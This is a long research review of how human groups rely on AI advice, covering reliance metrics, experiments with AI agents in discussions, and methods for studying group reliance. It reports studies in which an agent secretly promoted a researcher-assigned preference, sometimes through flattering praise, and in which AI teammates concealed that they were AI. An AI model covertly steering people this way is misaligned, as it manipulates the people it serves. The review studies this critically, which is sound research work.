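A workplace team usually needs the answer to the problem it is working on. In a class, the teacher usually has the answer already, and the exercise is meant to improve what students can do later. A group of students may therefore be right to ignore an AI that is more accurate than they are, even though this would count as under-reliance if judged only by the quality of their answer.

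There is some evidence that people remember less when they rely on AI. In the experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people with 30 minutes who had the AI from the start remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. In Gustafsson and colleagues' study, scores on a quiz four weeks later did not differ reliably (84% correct with AI and 89% without). But that quiz had only seven questions, and instructors had gone over every case with the students, which may have made up for any learning lost by using AI.

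A group can rely less on the AI's answers without using it less. Zhi and colleagues cite research on mathematics in which a language model's explanations helped students most if they had first tried the problems themselves. In a group, each student needs to try the problems first, since the one who types the questions may learn a good deal while the others watch.

Teachers also have to judge learning by more than enthusiasm. *Exploring the Usage of Generative AI for Group Project-Based Offline Art Courses* studied 132 primary-school pupils in China, some of whom used GPT-4 Turbo and an image generator in group projects. Their two teachers noticed more engagement but worried about misuse. Pupils with the AI were more satisfied than those without it, but a pupil can be satisfied with a picture without learning much about how to make one. Workplace teams with a trainee face the same conflict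 between finishing the work and learning from it, since the quickest way to finish today's task may leave the trainee less able to check the AI later.

### The same output in two settings

Suppose four medical students are treating a mannequin with a chest injury. A tube is draining blood from its chest, and their AI reads the figures and writes: "This patient may need emergency surgery. Call the surgeon now." No real patient is at risk, and their instructor knows the answer. The students should put the message aside until they have each decided what they would do and explained their reasons to one another. They should then compare their answer with the AI's and look up the guidance. If they simply obey the message, they may get the scenario right without practising how to make the decision themselves.

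A year later, the same four are junior doctors on the same shift. A real patient has the same injury, and the same AI gives the same message. One of them thinks it is mistaken, but the patient could die in the several minutes it would take to settle the question. A needless call would only make a surgeon take a short walk. They should call the surgeon at once, even if they think the AI is probably wrong, and go on examining the patient while they wait. The message alone doesn't justify opening the patient's chest, because that can't be undone and the surgeon will soon be there to judge.

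## How the AI takes part: visibility, timing, number and dissent

A group often can't change its task or its deadline, but it can usually change how the AI takes part. It can choose who sees the output, when it appears, how many AIs to consult and whether one of them should argue against the rest. Many proposed remedies for over-reliance simply make people follow the AI less often, which isn't an improvement in itself because people may also reject more of its right answers.

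Berger and colleagues separate the two effects with signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people tell a signal from noise. Taking the cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's, it defines

discrimination = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

where *z* turns a percentage into a position on a normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1). Someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often scores zero, however much advice they take. A second number, the response bias, measures their general willingness to take it.

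In the ten datasets that Berger's team analysed, people followed 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives a discrimination score of 0.43. Suppose a remedy cut these shares to 20% and 10%. Over-reliance would halve, but the score would barely change, at 0.44, so people would be no better at telling good advice from bad. Their accuracy on the disputed cases would fall by about five percentage points, because the AI was right in roughly 62% of them.

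### At the table, at the edge or in a private room

Social prominence is how strongly group members feel an AI's presence, through its name, voice, body, position or how often it speaks. Johnson and colleagues expected teams to overuse a prominent agent and neglect a distant one. Johnson and others then built a working agent, Lisa, for *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*. Lisa ran on GPT-4o and spoke in video calls with 18 pairs who already knew each other. In three discussions of 12 to 15 minutes, each pair advised an imaginary school on its pizzas, a course on global citizenship and the layout of a school on Mars. The researchers gave each person a starting preference. They also gave Lisa one, which it promoted without the pairs' knowledge.

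When Lisa was at the table, it could speak during any silence of three seconds or more. Pairs often challenged it together, and one partner's disagreement with it encouraged the other to question it too. But they also treated it like a colleague. They invited it to speak during lulls and asked it to confirm things they had already agreed on, which gave it more chances to promote its preference. Some participants held back their criticism because their partner was watching.

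In a second arrangement, Lisa stayed smaller and silent at the edge of the screen until someone invited it in. Most pairs did so early, often out of curiosity about its raised hand, although they had been expected to neglect it. They then kept it in even when it annoyed them. People rarely used their ability to remove it because doing so could start an argument ("Why'd you kick her out?").

In the third arrangement, each person consulted Lisa in a private room and decided what to bring back. This kept some advice out of the discussions but made them more competitive. One participant asked Lisa for "the best argument that'll just destroy their reasoning", while the partner was asking how to win that participant over. People also failed to notice Lisa's influence when it came with praise. One pair had agreed to build the course around cultural experiences. Lisa praised one partner's idea of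 a tea ceremony and linked it to trade routes, and trade then shaped the rest of the discussion.

Participants with strong preferences reported looking for errors more when Lisa was at the edge than when they consulted it privately. Among those with flexible preferences, there was no reliable difference. None of the tasks had a right answer, so the study can't show whether anyone resisted Lisa's bad suggestions more than its good ones. Prominence and control also changed together, so it is hard to say which of them mattered.

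### The same error for everyone

Johnson's workshops also revealed a tension between judging an agent's output together and leaving each person in control of it. When people use private assistants, the effect on errors depends on whether those assistants make the same mistakes. Suppose again that each of the charity's five board members has a 20% chance of noticing an error, and that an AI is right 80% of the time.

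With a shared assistant, a wrong answer reaches all five members, but one sceptic can alert the other four. If a single objection always corrects an error, and nobody objects to a right answer, the board is right about 93% of the time. If each member has a private assistant, adopts its answer and then votes, the board is right 94% of the time, provided the assistants' errors are unrelated. But if the five assistants run on the same model and make the same errors, the vote corrects an error only when at least three members notice it separately, and the board's accuracy falls to 81%.

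The board would struggle to notice this last problem, because five copies of one answer look like five opinions. Members who use private assistants should therefore tell their colleagues which arguments came from an assistant. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* suggests that the software could show traces of private use, which might also discourage people from using an assistant only to win.

### Teammates that nobody knows are AI

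People can't make allowances for an AI if they don't know it is there. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* reports an experiment in which 905 people joined ten-minute text chats in groups of three. One or two members of a group could be AIs with ordinary names. The groups ranked items for survival in the cold, discussed a dilemma about a self-driving car or invented a film plot. Some AIs had a supportive persona, while others had a contrarian one and questioned whatever the group was starting to agree on. The researchers told participants about the AIs only at the end.

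Participants labelled 31% of the AIs as AI, but also 28% of the humans, so they could barely tell the two apart. Groups with one contrarian AI reported psychological safety 0.67 standard deviations lower than all-human groups did, which means their members felt less free to take risks and raise problems. Raters who didn't know which groups contained AIs also judged these groups' discussions 0.86 standard deviations worse. One supportive AI improved the rated discussion by 0.59 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on psychological safety.

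Yet the contrarian AI seems to have helped people think about the survival task. Those who had worked with one improved their own rankings by about 0.85 standard deviations more than people from all-human groups. Disagreement may not fully explain this, because people who had worked with two supportive AIs also improved more than those from all-human groups, by 0.62. The AIs replaced human members, so some of the effects may come from having fewer people in the group. The researchers also didn't record which suggestions participants adopted, so the improvement can't be attributed to participants getting better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

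Concealing that a teammate is an AI makes appropriate reliance harder, even if the AI is polite and accurate. If the concealed AI runs on the same model as the group's known assistant, its agreement looks like independent confirmation from a colleague but may add no evidence.

### Human judgements first

People seem to resist wrong advice better when they have already formed a view. The simplest way to use this is to collect everyone's private answer before showing the AI's output. The disadvantage is that people who have committed to an answer also resist correct advice.

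Berger's tie-breaking procedure avoids this, because a second person settles any disagreement between the first person and the AI without seeing the AI's answer. These tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. Their discrimination score was 0.48, hardly better than the 0.43 for ordinary advice-taking. The procedure did better mainly because the tie-breakers sided with the AI more often.

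The procedure therefore remedies under-reliance. When the AI was right, as it was in 77% of cases, the procedure was about ten percentage points more accurate than showing people the advice, but it was about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. On these averages, a group that took the AI's answer in every disagreement would have done about as well as one that asked a second person.

However, the choice of tie-breaker matters a good deal. Berger's team divided people into three equal groups by their accuracy without AI. When the tie-breaker came from the top group, the procedure beat AI advice by 17 points if the first person was a low performer, 9.7 points if they were a middle performer and 5.6 points if they were a high performer. When the tie-breaker came from the bottom group, the procedure did one to three points worse than AI advice. The charity's board would do best to make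 the former teacher its tie-breaker on questions about her old district.

Berger's team only simulated the procedure, but a live group could try it without separating its members. Each member would write down an answer before seeing the output, and the group would agree in advance whose answer breaks a tie. This takes a few minutes and needs a question with definite options. Natali's comparison of the two orders didn't settle whether members should also talk before they see the output. If an agent posts its answer unprompted before anyone has written one down, the group can no longer collect independent answers.

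### Ideas every three minutes

Mukhopadhyay, Salubre and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Impact Of Proactive Generative AI Agent Roles*, tested unprompted AI contributions under time pressure. Six groups of four volunteers from a Honda research institute had 20 minutes for each of three escape-room puzzles. They worked on one without AI, one with a facilitator called Fiona, and one with an agent called Ava. Fiona summarised the discussion, gave time reminders and suggested ways to divide the work. Ava announced a new idea every three minutes and answered typed questions. A reasoning model had produced Ava's ideas in advance. None gave away a solution, but about half connected the right parts of the puzzle, so a good group would have used some and ignored others.

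Groups scored higher with Fiona than with Ava (*p* = 0.006), though neither condition differed reliably from working without AI. Ava increased participants' workload. Some groups waited for Ava's next idea instead of dividing up the puzzle, and one participant said, "I just trusted her completely". Participants nevertheless rated Ava better than Fiona for coordination, and nobody credited Fiona with the higher scores. A group's opinion of an agent may therefore be a poor guide to whether the agent helps.

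Nine of the 24 participants valued Ava's ideas when the group was stuck, while 14 described them as interruptions. Letting the group decide when to call on the agent may not solve this, because the pairs who could summon Lisa did so too early and then didn't send it away. It might work better to keep the agent silent for the first few minutes and let it contribute only after progress has stalled. The researchers didn't report which of Ava's ideas each group acted on, so it isn't clear whether the groups that did badly followed the wrong ones or just lost time reading them.

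### One AI, three or five

Asking several AIs could help people discriminate between correct and incorrect advice, because disagreement among the AIs shows which questions are doubtful. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site, who each decided alone. Each person made 50 predictions about either incomes, reoffending or speed-dating outcomes, first unaided and then with advice from one, three or five AIs. The AIs were decision trees, which are simple statistical models, and each was right 70% of the time. GPT-4o put their reasons into words.

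Participants gave better final answers with three AIs than with one on the income task (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and the dating task (medians of 68% and 64%), but not reliably on the reoffending task. Five AIs brought no further benefit. The next table covers the panels of three AIs and the cases where a participant first disagreed with the majority of the AIs.

| Task | Opinion of the three AIs | Participants followed a right majority | Participants followed a wrong majority |
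|---|---|---|---|
| Income | unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | one dissents | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | one dissents | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | one dissents | 37% | 35% |

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that consensus encouraged over-reliance and that a single dissenting AI eased the pressure to conform. Both effects appear in the table, but the dissenter reduced people's use of right advice about as much as their use of wrong advice. With or without a dissenter, people followed right and wrong majorities at similar rates, so their discrimination between the two was close to zero. The figures for unanimous mistakes are the least certain, because the AIs were rarely all wrong.

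Some of the change was still sensible, because people should trust a unanimous panel more than a divided one. If the AIs' errors were independent, a unanimous panel of three would be right 93% of the time and a two-to-one majority 70%. But the participants were right only 64% of the time on their own, so they would have done better to follow even the divided panel every time, and they usually didn't.

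The results for five AIs suggest that people also misread close votes. Under the log-odds rule, three-to-two and two-to-one votes should count equally, because the majority leads by one AI in both. But participants followed a correct majority less often when the vote was three to two (22% to 31% of the time, depending on the task) than when it was two to one (31% to 46%). Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. A group with several AIs could avoid this confusion by looking at the margin rather than reading every AI's reasons.

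In a further condition, the researchers gave three AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone, which had no reliable effect on reliance or accuracy. Human-like presentation may therefore matter less than an agent's place in the conversation, at least for people who read advice alone. In a group, a dissenting AI could also give a doubtful member the confidence to object, an effect this experiment couldn't detect. Several chats with the same model don't provide independent opinions, since they are likely to repeat one another's mistakes.

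### An AI that argues the other side

A dissenting AI in these panels had reached a different answer, so its dissent was evidence. A devil's advocate argues against a position whether or not it is wrong, so its objection alone shouldn't change anyone's mind. It can help a group tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice only if its arguments, or the discussion they start, are more convincing when the AI it opposes is wrong.

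*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with an AI devil's advocate. Members of 120 online groups predicted whether eight defendants would reoffend, first privately and then after seeing and discussing a risk model's prediction. The researchers had left Black defendants with few previous offences out of the model's training data, and the model was right on only 37.5% of the profiles of such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate, challenging either the risk model or the group's majority. It either posted three questions at the start of the discussion or replied throughout.

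Only the version that challenged the risk model throughout made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate (*p* = 0.047). The gain was probably about half a question out of eight. With four versions, chance alone could produce at least one such result almost one time in five. No version significantly changed how much groups relied on the risk model's wrong predictions. The improvement came mostly from familiar kinds of defendant, although groups needed the most help with unfamiliar ones, where the risk model was usually wrong.

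Groups using this most accurate version talked for longer, but their members rated teammates' information as less useful than members of groups without a devil's advocate did (3.82 compared with 4.41 out of 5). They also rated their own performance lowest of all the groups. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument made members uncomfortable. Some groups started ignoring the devil's advocate when it repeated itself.

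Later studies of dissent have found more favourable results, but they haven't shown that it improves discrimination. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* describes a system by Lee and colleagues that challenged the majority view in live discussions, reduced groupthink and improved decisions. The same approach had no clear effect in Chiang's experiment. The GPT-5 facilitator for hiring decisions also argued for alternatives, but it did several other things that could explain why its groups made better choices.

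As a devil's advocate, GPT-3.5 often asked about facts that nobody had. Much stronger models might do better, but they could also argue more persuasively against right answers. It seems safer to have the AI help a member who already disagrees, as in the study of dissenters in groups with unequal power. A devil's advocate objects regardless, but a member's doubt is at least some evidence that the group is wrong.

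### Confidence scores and explanations

There is only weak evidence that explanations help even individuals see when an AI is wrong. Berger's team examined 16 conditions in which people received explained advice and found no clear overall improvement in their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Dermatologists who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw plain advice. In Chen's experiment with tutors, GPT-4's written reasoning made people follow its advice more, whether the advice was right or wrong.

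Explanations are harder to use in a live discussion because members aren't listening to one another while they read. Often one person reads the explanation and passes on a summary, which may leave out the weak step. In the escape rooms, each of Ava's ideas came with two buttons, one asking how it had arrived at the idea and one asking for a variation. Across all six groups, participants pressed these buttons twice in total, while they typed 67 questions of their own. They wanted information from Ava, but mostly about the puzzle rather than how Ava had reached its ideas.

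Explanations may also help groups, because several people reading the same explanation have more chances to find a mistake in it, and one who does can point it out to the rest. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* cites a 2025 experiment by de Brito Duarte and colleagues as evidence that groups rely less on AI when it explains its recommendations. Relying less helps only if the recommendations the group rejects are mainly wrong. That is most likely when the explanation contains something members can check on the spot, such as a sum or a quoted figure.

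A confidence score is quick to read, and an accurate one could help a group a good deal. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time on half of the questions and 65% on the other half. Three group members are each right 70% of the time on both halves. Without a score, they can't tell which half a question belongs to, so their best rule is to overrule the AI only when all three disagree with it, which makes them right 84.7% of the time. With an accurate score for each answer, they could follow the AI when the score is 95% and their own majority vote when it is 65%, and they would be right 86.7% of the time.

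This gain comes entirely from members getting better at distinguishing the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. One member could watch the confidence score and tell the others which rule applies. But if the AI showed 95% confidence on every question, the same members would never overrule it and would be right only 80% of the time, so they would be better off without the score. Before using a confidence score, a group should check how often the AI's "95%" answers have been right on questions like the group's own.

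## How to study reliance in live group work

To test whether a feature such as an accurate confidence score helps live groups, a researcher must know which AI answers were wrong, what each group would have decided without the AI, and how many groups are needed to tell a real difference from chance. Most of the studies described so far lacked at least one of these.

### A scripted AI or a live one

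With a scripted AI, the researcher fixes every output in advance. Natali's chatbot worked this way, and so did the COMPAS predictions that Chiang and colleagues showed participants. Every group sees the same outputs, so differences between groups can't come from the AI. But a scripted AI can't answer questions the researcher didn't foresee, and groups using generative AI ask many follow-up questions.

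A live model can respond to anything, which makes it more realistic but harder to control. Its arguments for an answer may be strong in one session and weak in the next. It may also behave in ways the researcher did not intend. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Deliberate Lab*, report that participants' pseudonyms, such as "Anonymous Bear", occasionally led AI agents to make puns. Faster models also replied so quickly that they dominated the conversation until the developers added a typing delay.

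A sensible compromise is to set the AI's answers in advance and let a live model explain them, as Jones and colleagues did by assigning a model an answer to defend. The researcher then has to read the transcripts, because the model may abandon an assigned wrong answer when questioned and so correct the error for the group.

Models also change between sessions, and stronger ones soon replace them. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) notes that a result can stay sound for the version studied while becoming less informative about the version in use. It recommends separating the technology, which changes quickly, from functions and purposes that last longer. In research on reliance, the lasting features include the AI's accuracy, who sees its output and whether it posts first. An experiment that compares an AI at 80% accuracy with one at 95% will stay useful longer than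 a test of one named model.

Researchers can also reduce the problems caused by model updates by running all conditions in the same weeks, so that an update affects them equally, and by recording the exact model version and instructions. Other researchers may still be unable to repeat the study. Ju and Aral (2026) warn in *Pairit* that other laboratories may be unable to obtain the same version of a commercial model later. A model with downloadable weights avoids this problem but may be weaker than the models people use at work.

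### Planted or natural errors

Strong models make too few natural errors for a short experiment. If an AI is right 95% of the time and each group answers six questions, 74% of groups will see no mistakes. Researchers can plant errors so that every group faces the same ones, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and too many will teach groups to distrust the AI.

The best errors to plant are probably ones the model has made. A researcher can run the model on several hundred questions beforehand, keep a sample of its wrong answers and mix them with right ones. The errors are then realistic, although they will be more frequent than in normal use.

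### Composition by assignment or by observation

Existing groups have real working relationships, and researchers can simply observe who is in them. *When Student Groups Use Generative AI in Collaborative Activities*, for example, uses video recordings to relate group composition to AI use. The drawback is that groups differing in one respect usually differ in others. A team with more experts may also be older, better paid and more used to working together.

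Researchers can instead assemble groups from a pool of participants. Qian's team describes an experiment without AI in which psychologists sorted 1,000 people from an online waiting room into 250 groups of four, each with two men and two people who were not men. Researchers could use the same procedure to put exactly one expert in each of half the groups.

Randomly assigning people to groups does not randomise their traits. A researcher can decide which group a wheelchair user joins, but not who uses a wheelchair. Wheelchair users may differ from other participants in age, income or health, and any of these could affect how they treat an AI.

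### Text, voice or a shared room

Text chat is inexpensive and records exactly who wrote what and when, but it removes hesitation, tone and interruptions, and it favours fast typists. Voice restores these cues, but people talk over one another and transcription software makes mistakes. In a shared room, members can also nod, frown or murmur to a neighbour. The researcher needs cameras to capture this and has to bring everyone to one place, which usually means a small sample.

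In two of the three experiments that Choi and colleagues combined, students typed to one another while sitting in the same classroom, so they could presumably see some reactions that the chat log did not contain.

### Laboratory or field

Laboratory experiments allow random assignment and questions with known answers, but the participants are usually strangers with little to lose. Field experiments involve real colleagues, deadlines and consequences, but it may be years before anyone knows the right answer, and planting errors in real decisions would be unethical.

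*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists other threats. People assigned to work without AI may use it anyway, effects can spread within teams, and some people follow the instructions for using AI while others don't. Assigning every member of a team to the same condition prevents teammates in different conditions from influencing each other. If teams share their work, the researcher may have to assign whole departments, which takes many more people.

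Some designs combine artificial work with real outcomes. Ju and Aral recruited 2,234 people online to produce advertising campaigns in pairs, with a human or an AI partner, and then tested the campaigns in a real market.

### Why the group is the unit, and how many it takes

Three people who must agree on an answer produce one decision, not three. Even if they answer separately afterwards, their answers will resemble one another because they have heard the same arguments. With groups of *m* people whose answers have a correlation of *r* within the group, the sample is worth

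number of people ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent people. At a correlation of 0.5, 384 people in groups of three are worth only 192.

Some published analyses treat repeated observations from the same person or group as independent. Chiang's team compared reliance group by group, but treated each rating of how much credit the AI deserved as a separate observation. About 1,117 ratings came from 93 individuals and 92 groups, so the finding that group members gave the AI more credit is less certain than its *p*-value suggests. Choi's team similarly based its finding about social language on more than 2,600 observations from 74 teams.

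For two conditions of equal size, the number of groups needed in each is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the difference between the conditions divided by the standard deviation between groups. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For half a standard deviation, the answer is about 64 groups per condition after a small-sample correction, or 384 people in threes.

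Detecting an interaction takes far more groups. Suppose an expert improves a group's reliance by half a standard deviation on one kind of task and not at all on another. To detect that, a researcher has to compare two differences, each with its own random error, which doubles the number of groups per cell to about 128. There are now four cells, so the study needs 512 groups of three, or 1,536 people. If the expert helps on both tasks but half as much on the second, the interaction is only a quarter of a standard deviation, and the study needs about 6,000 people.

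The next table gives the smallest difference that some existing comparisons had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Comparison | Sample | Smallest detectable difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues: individuals and groups | 93 and 92 | 0.41 |
| Chiang and colleagues: diverse and other groups | 13 and 79 | 0.85 |
| Han and Ren: one AI link and two | 40 and 20 pairs | 0.78 |
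| Riedl and colleagues: interaction of helpfulness and voice | 5 teams in each of 4 cells | 2.7 |

Chiang's main comparison was large enough to detect a moderate effect, but the comparison of diverse groups was not. Research on composition typically has this problem because researchers recruit enough people for their main question and sort the groups by composition afterwards, which leaves small and uneven categories. Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find, because only large differences reach significance. Most findings on composition are therefore hypotheses to test in larger experiments.

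Chiang's published standard deviations for agreement with the AI are also inconsistent. They are 0.27 for the diverse groups and 0.28 for the others, but 0.24 for all groups combined, which can't be lower than both. If 0.27 and 0.28 are correct, the *p*-value should be about 0.08 rather than 0.033.

Asking each group more questions can reduce the number of groups needed. COMPAS was wrong on only about 2.6 of the six questions each group faced, so a group's over-reliance score depended heavily on chance. The scores had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, and chance alone would produce about 29. If the AI gave each group 12 wrong answers, the standard deviation would fall to about 21 points. Detecting a difference of 16.5 points (half the original standard deviation) would then take about 26 groups per condition instead of 64. This would require a longer session or a less accurate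 AI.

### Following a judgement through the discussion

Ideally, each member answers privately three times: before seeing the AI's output, after seeing it but before any discussion, and after the group has decided. A change between the first two answers shows the AI's direct influence, and a change between the last two shows the discussion's influence. If the group's answer differs from most members' last private answers, people probably went along with it without being convinced.

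Asking people for an early answer can make them defend it. A researcher can measure this effect by skipping the early questions in a random share of groups. Attitude surveys are useful but can't replace participants' answers. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), for instance, participants completed surveys before the experiment, after each round and at the end. These covered their experience with AI and their opinions of the facilitator and the discussion.

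The conversation shows how the answers changed. It is most useful to follow one AI claim at a time and code who introduces it, who repeats it, who questions or checks it, and whether it ends up in the decision. For example, an AI might tell the charity's board that a school has 900 pupils. The treasurer uses the figure in the budget, and the former teacher says that it dates from before the school lost a building. Nobody replies, and the figure stays. A researcher who looked only at the final budget couldn't tell that anyone had noticed the error, and might conclude that the board needs help spotting mistakes when it needs to listen to the member who spotted one.

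Two people should code each conversation separately and then compare their codes. Neither should know which AI claims are wrong, because that knowledge could lead them to see an objection as brave when the AI was wrong and stubborn when it was right.

### Group Communication Analysis

Coding by hand is slow and can miss patterns in the order of messages. *Group communication analysis* (Dowell, Nixon and Graesser, 2018) presents an automated way to measure who responds to whom.

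1. List the messages in order, with the author of each.
2. Turn each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The original method learns from a large collection of texts which words occur in similar contexts, gives each word its own list, and adds up the lists for the words in a message.
3. Compare messages using the cosine of the angle between their lists. Messages on the same subject score close to 1 and unrelated ones close to 0.
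4. For each ordered pair of members, average the similarity between one member's messages and those the other writes one turn later. Do the same for two turns later, three turns later and so on, up to a chosen limit.
5. Average these figures, which gives a score for how closely each member follows each of the others.

A member's responsivity is their average score for following others, and their social impact is others' average score for following them. Internal cohesion is the same calculation applied to a member's own messages, and it is high if they repeat themselves. The other three measures are participation, the share of content that is new to the conversation, and the amount of content per word.

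Suppose the limit is three turns, and Ben's messages have an average similarity of 0.6 to the AI's messages one turn earlier, 0.4 to those two turns earlier and 0.2 to those three turns earlier. His score for following the AI is the mean of these values, 0.4. Ana, a quieter member, writes only once, directly after the AI, with a similarity of 0.6. The formula counts her two missing intervals as zero, so she scores only 0.2. Quiet members can therefore look unresponsive even when their messages are similar to what came before.

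Participation scores also can't be compared directly between groups of different sizes, because the measure subtracts an equal share from a member's actual share of the messages. Someone who writes 75% of the messages in a pair scores 0.25, while someone who writes 50% in a group of three scores 0.17, although both write one and a half times their equal share. Dowell and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and suggest dividing by the equal share instead.

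For groups with an AI, researchers should calculate separately how closely people follow the AI and how closely they follow one another. This would test the earlier suggestion that students in Choi's experiment gave the AI some of the attention they would otherwise have given each other.

The main limitation of measuring similarity in research on reliance is that it doesn't show whether a group agrees with the AI. "The enrolment figure is right" and "the enrolment figure is wrong" score as very similar because they are about the same thing. The method can find the passages where a group takes up an AI's claim, but someone still has to read them to see how the group responded. By reading, Choi and colleagues learned that students often treated the AI as a secretary, asking it to repeat the list so far or confirm that an item mattered. Asking for confirmation may be over-reliance, unlike asking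 for the list, which is a convenience.

### Dropouts, consent and platforms

In live group work, one person's departure changes the group for everyone else. If each person has a 10% chance of leaving, only 73% of groups of three will finish intact. Of the 1,444 workers who passed Chiang's recruitment stage, 326 provided data for the main experiment. The study's software prompted group members who were idle for one minute and removed them after two, which helps explain why so many groups shrank to pairs.

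It is safer to wait until a group is complete before assigning it to a condition. People left without a group can then do a separate paid task instead of joining the individual arm, as they did in Chiang's experiment. The researcher should decide in advance whether to analyze groups that lose members, and should report dropouts for each condition, because if an irritating AI drives people away, the remaining groups will make it look better than it is.

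Consent is also harder to manage in groups, because a recording of one person includes the others. Participants should know before they start what will happen to the transcript if somebody withdraws, and whether their words go to a commercial AI provider. They should also know about any recording they might not expect, such as the keystroke-by-keystroke record of shared document edits that Ju and Aral's platform can make. If the experiment involves planted errors or a concealed AI, the researcher should explain this afterwards and correct any false information.

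Researchers can use Deliberate Lab, an open-source platform from Google DeepMind, to run live groups of people and AI agents without programming. They can also transfer participants between groups, send attention checks and replace people who leave. In 12 months, the platform recorded 597 experiments and 9,195 participant entries, although many of the experiments were trials without participants. Participants passed 75% of the 527 attention checks researchers sent.

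Pairit puts the whole experiment, including the AI's instructions and the rules for forming groups, in one file that other researchers can inspect and reuse. It also records the model's version and settings. Ju and Aral rate it ahead of five other platforms, but they co-founded the company that develops it. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) presents a free tool for experiments in which people consult a model privately. The tool adds a chat window to survey software such as Qualtrics.

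### Workshops, field experiments and simulations

Speculative workshops are useful for finding questions to study. Participants in Johnson's mixed-reality study raised concerns about expertise, lived experience and effort that a researcher might not have thought to measure. But predictions about behaviour can be wrong. The researchers expected teams to neglect an agent at the edge of the screen, and the teams did not.

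CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work, held a research workshop on the subject in Bergen, Norway, in October 2025. *Augmenting Collaborative Problem-Solving* (Johnson, Rick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the workshop's four themes: the role of generative AI in groups; ways of interacting with it; evaluating its influence and designing for appropriate reliance; and how group practices change around it. The organisers included Ming Yin, a co-author of the COMPAS experiment. The agenda shows which questions researchers consider important but contains no results.

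Field experiments such as the one at Procter & Gamble can show whether access to AI improves real work, but rarely whether people accepted the right parts of its output, because nobody has marked which parts were wrong. Researchers could partly address this by having specialists check a sample of the AI's suggestions afterwards.

Simulations can show what would follow from an assumption. In Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, 400 simulated users face 100 tasks each. For each task, they can solve it alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check it. They learn from the results, and some versions of the model add social proof, which means that accepting an answer unchecked becomes more attractive when neighbours have just done so:

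value of accepting unchecked = expected quality of the answer − cost of using the AI + *s* × share of neighbours who accepted unchecked

With a poor AI and hard tasks, raising *s* from 0 to 0.6 cuts the share of answers that users check from 29% to 0.2%, even though the AI gets no better. By contrast, when users only share their experiences of the AI, their trust converges but over-reliance barely changes.

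Biswas also compares remedies when *s* is 0.3 and users check only 4% of answers. Making checking visible raises this to 100%, while making it easier raises it to only 12%. But the comparison is uneven because the simulation gives visible checking a pull of 1.0, more than three times that of visible unchecked use. With a weaker pull, checking recovers only partially.

The model therefore shows only that social proof could cause people to stop checking. Biswas presents the results as hypotheses and has not fitted the model to human data. The simulated users also don't discuss anything or make a joint decision. A live experiment could test the central assumption by showing members of some groups how many colleagues checked the last answer and hiding this from other groups.

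Language models can also simulate participants in pilot studies. Ju and Aral are developing such pilots for Pairit, but acknowledge that simulated participants may miss much of the social behaviour of real teams. These pilots are useful for finding a broken timer or a confusing instruction, but would be a poor way to estimate how often people catch an AI's mistakes, particularly if the simulated participants and the AI run on the same model and share its errors.

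### An experiment on lived experience and task type

A member's lived experience may help a group tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but only on questions that depend on that experience. To test this hypothesis, a researcher could form 256 groups of three. Half would include one person who has used a manual wheelchair every day for at least five years, and the other half would have no wheelchair user. The researcher would assign everyone else to the two kinds of group at random.

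Every group would do two tasks, in random order, about getting around a city in a manual wheelchair. Each task would have 20 yes-or-no questions. In the experience task, groups would see photographs and a short video and judge, for example, whether a daily wheelchair user could get through a door unaided. In the records task, they would answer questions about facts such as a station's lift hours, and would be given documents that contain the answers. Researchers would run pilot tests to make the two tasks equally hard for people who don't use wheelchairs.

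The experience task needs right answers that don't depend on one person's opinion. Ten other long-term users of manual wheelchairs would therefore try each place in advance, and the researcher would keep only the questions that at least nine of them answered the same way.

Because every group does both tasks, the design needs 768 people, half of the 1,536 calculated earlier, even if a group's two scores are unrelated. Of those 768, 128 would be wheelchair users. To allow for a 10% dropout rate, the researcher should start with about 350 groups.

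A shared assistant would give every group the same 20 answers on each task, 15 right and five wrong. The wrong answers would be real mistakes collected from a current model, and the same version of that model would answer the group's questions in a text chat. Members would answer privately, see the AI's answer, answer privately again, discuss the question and give a joint answer. They would then answer privately once more. The researchers would not tell the group that it included a wheelchair user, so she could decide whether to mention it.

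The main measure would be the share of the AI's right answers that a group accepts minus the share of the AI's wrong answers that the group accepts. The researcher would also calculate the two reliance ratios from the first private answers, and code who questioned each wrong answer and how the others responded. The next table shows possible results on the main measure, in percentage points.

| Result | Experience task, with and without a wheelchair user | Records task, with and without a wheelchair user | Hypothesis |
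|---|---|---|---|
| Better judgement where experience matters | 55 and 40 | 50 and 50 | supported |
| Better judgement on both tasks | 55 and 40 | 65 and 50 | not supported |
| More caution, but no better judgement | 40 and 40 | 50 and 50 | not supported |

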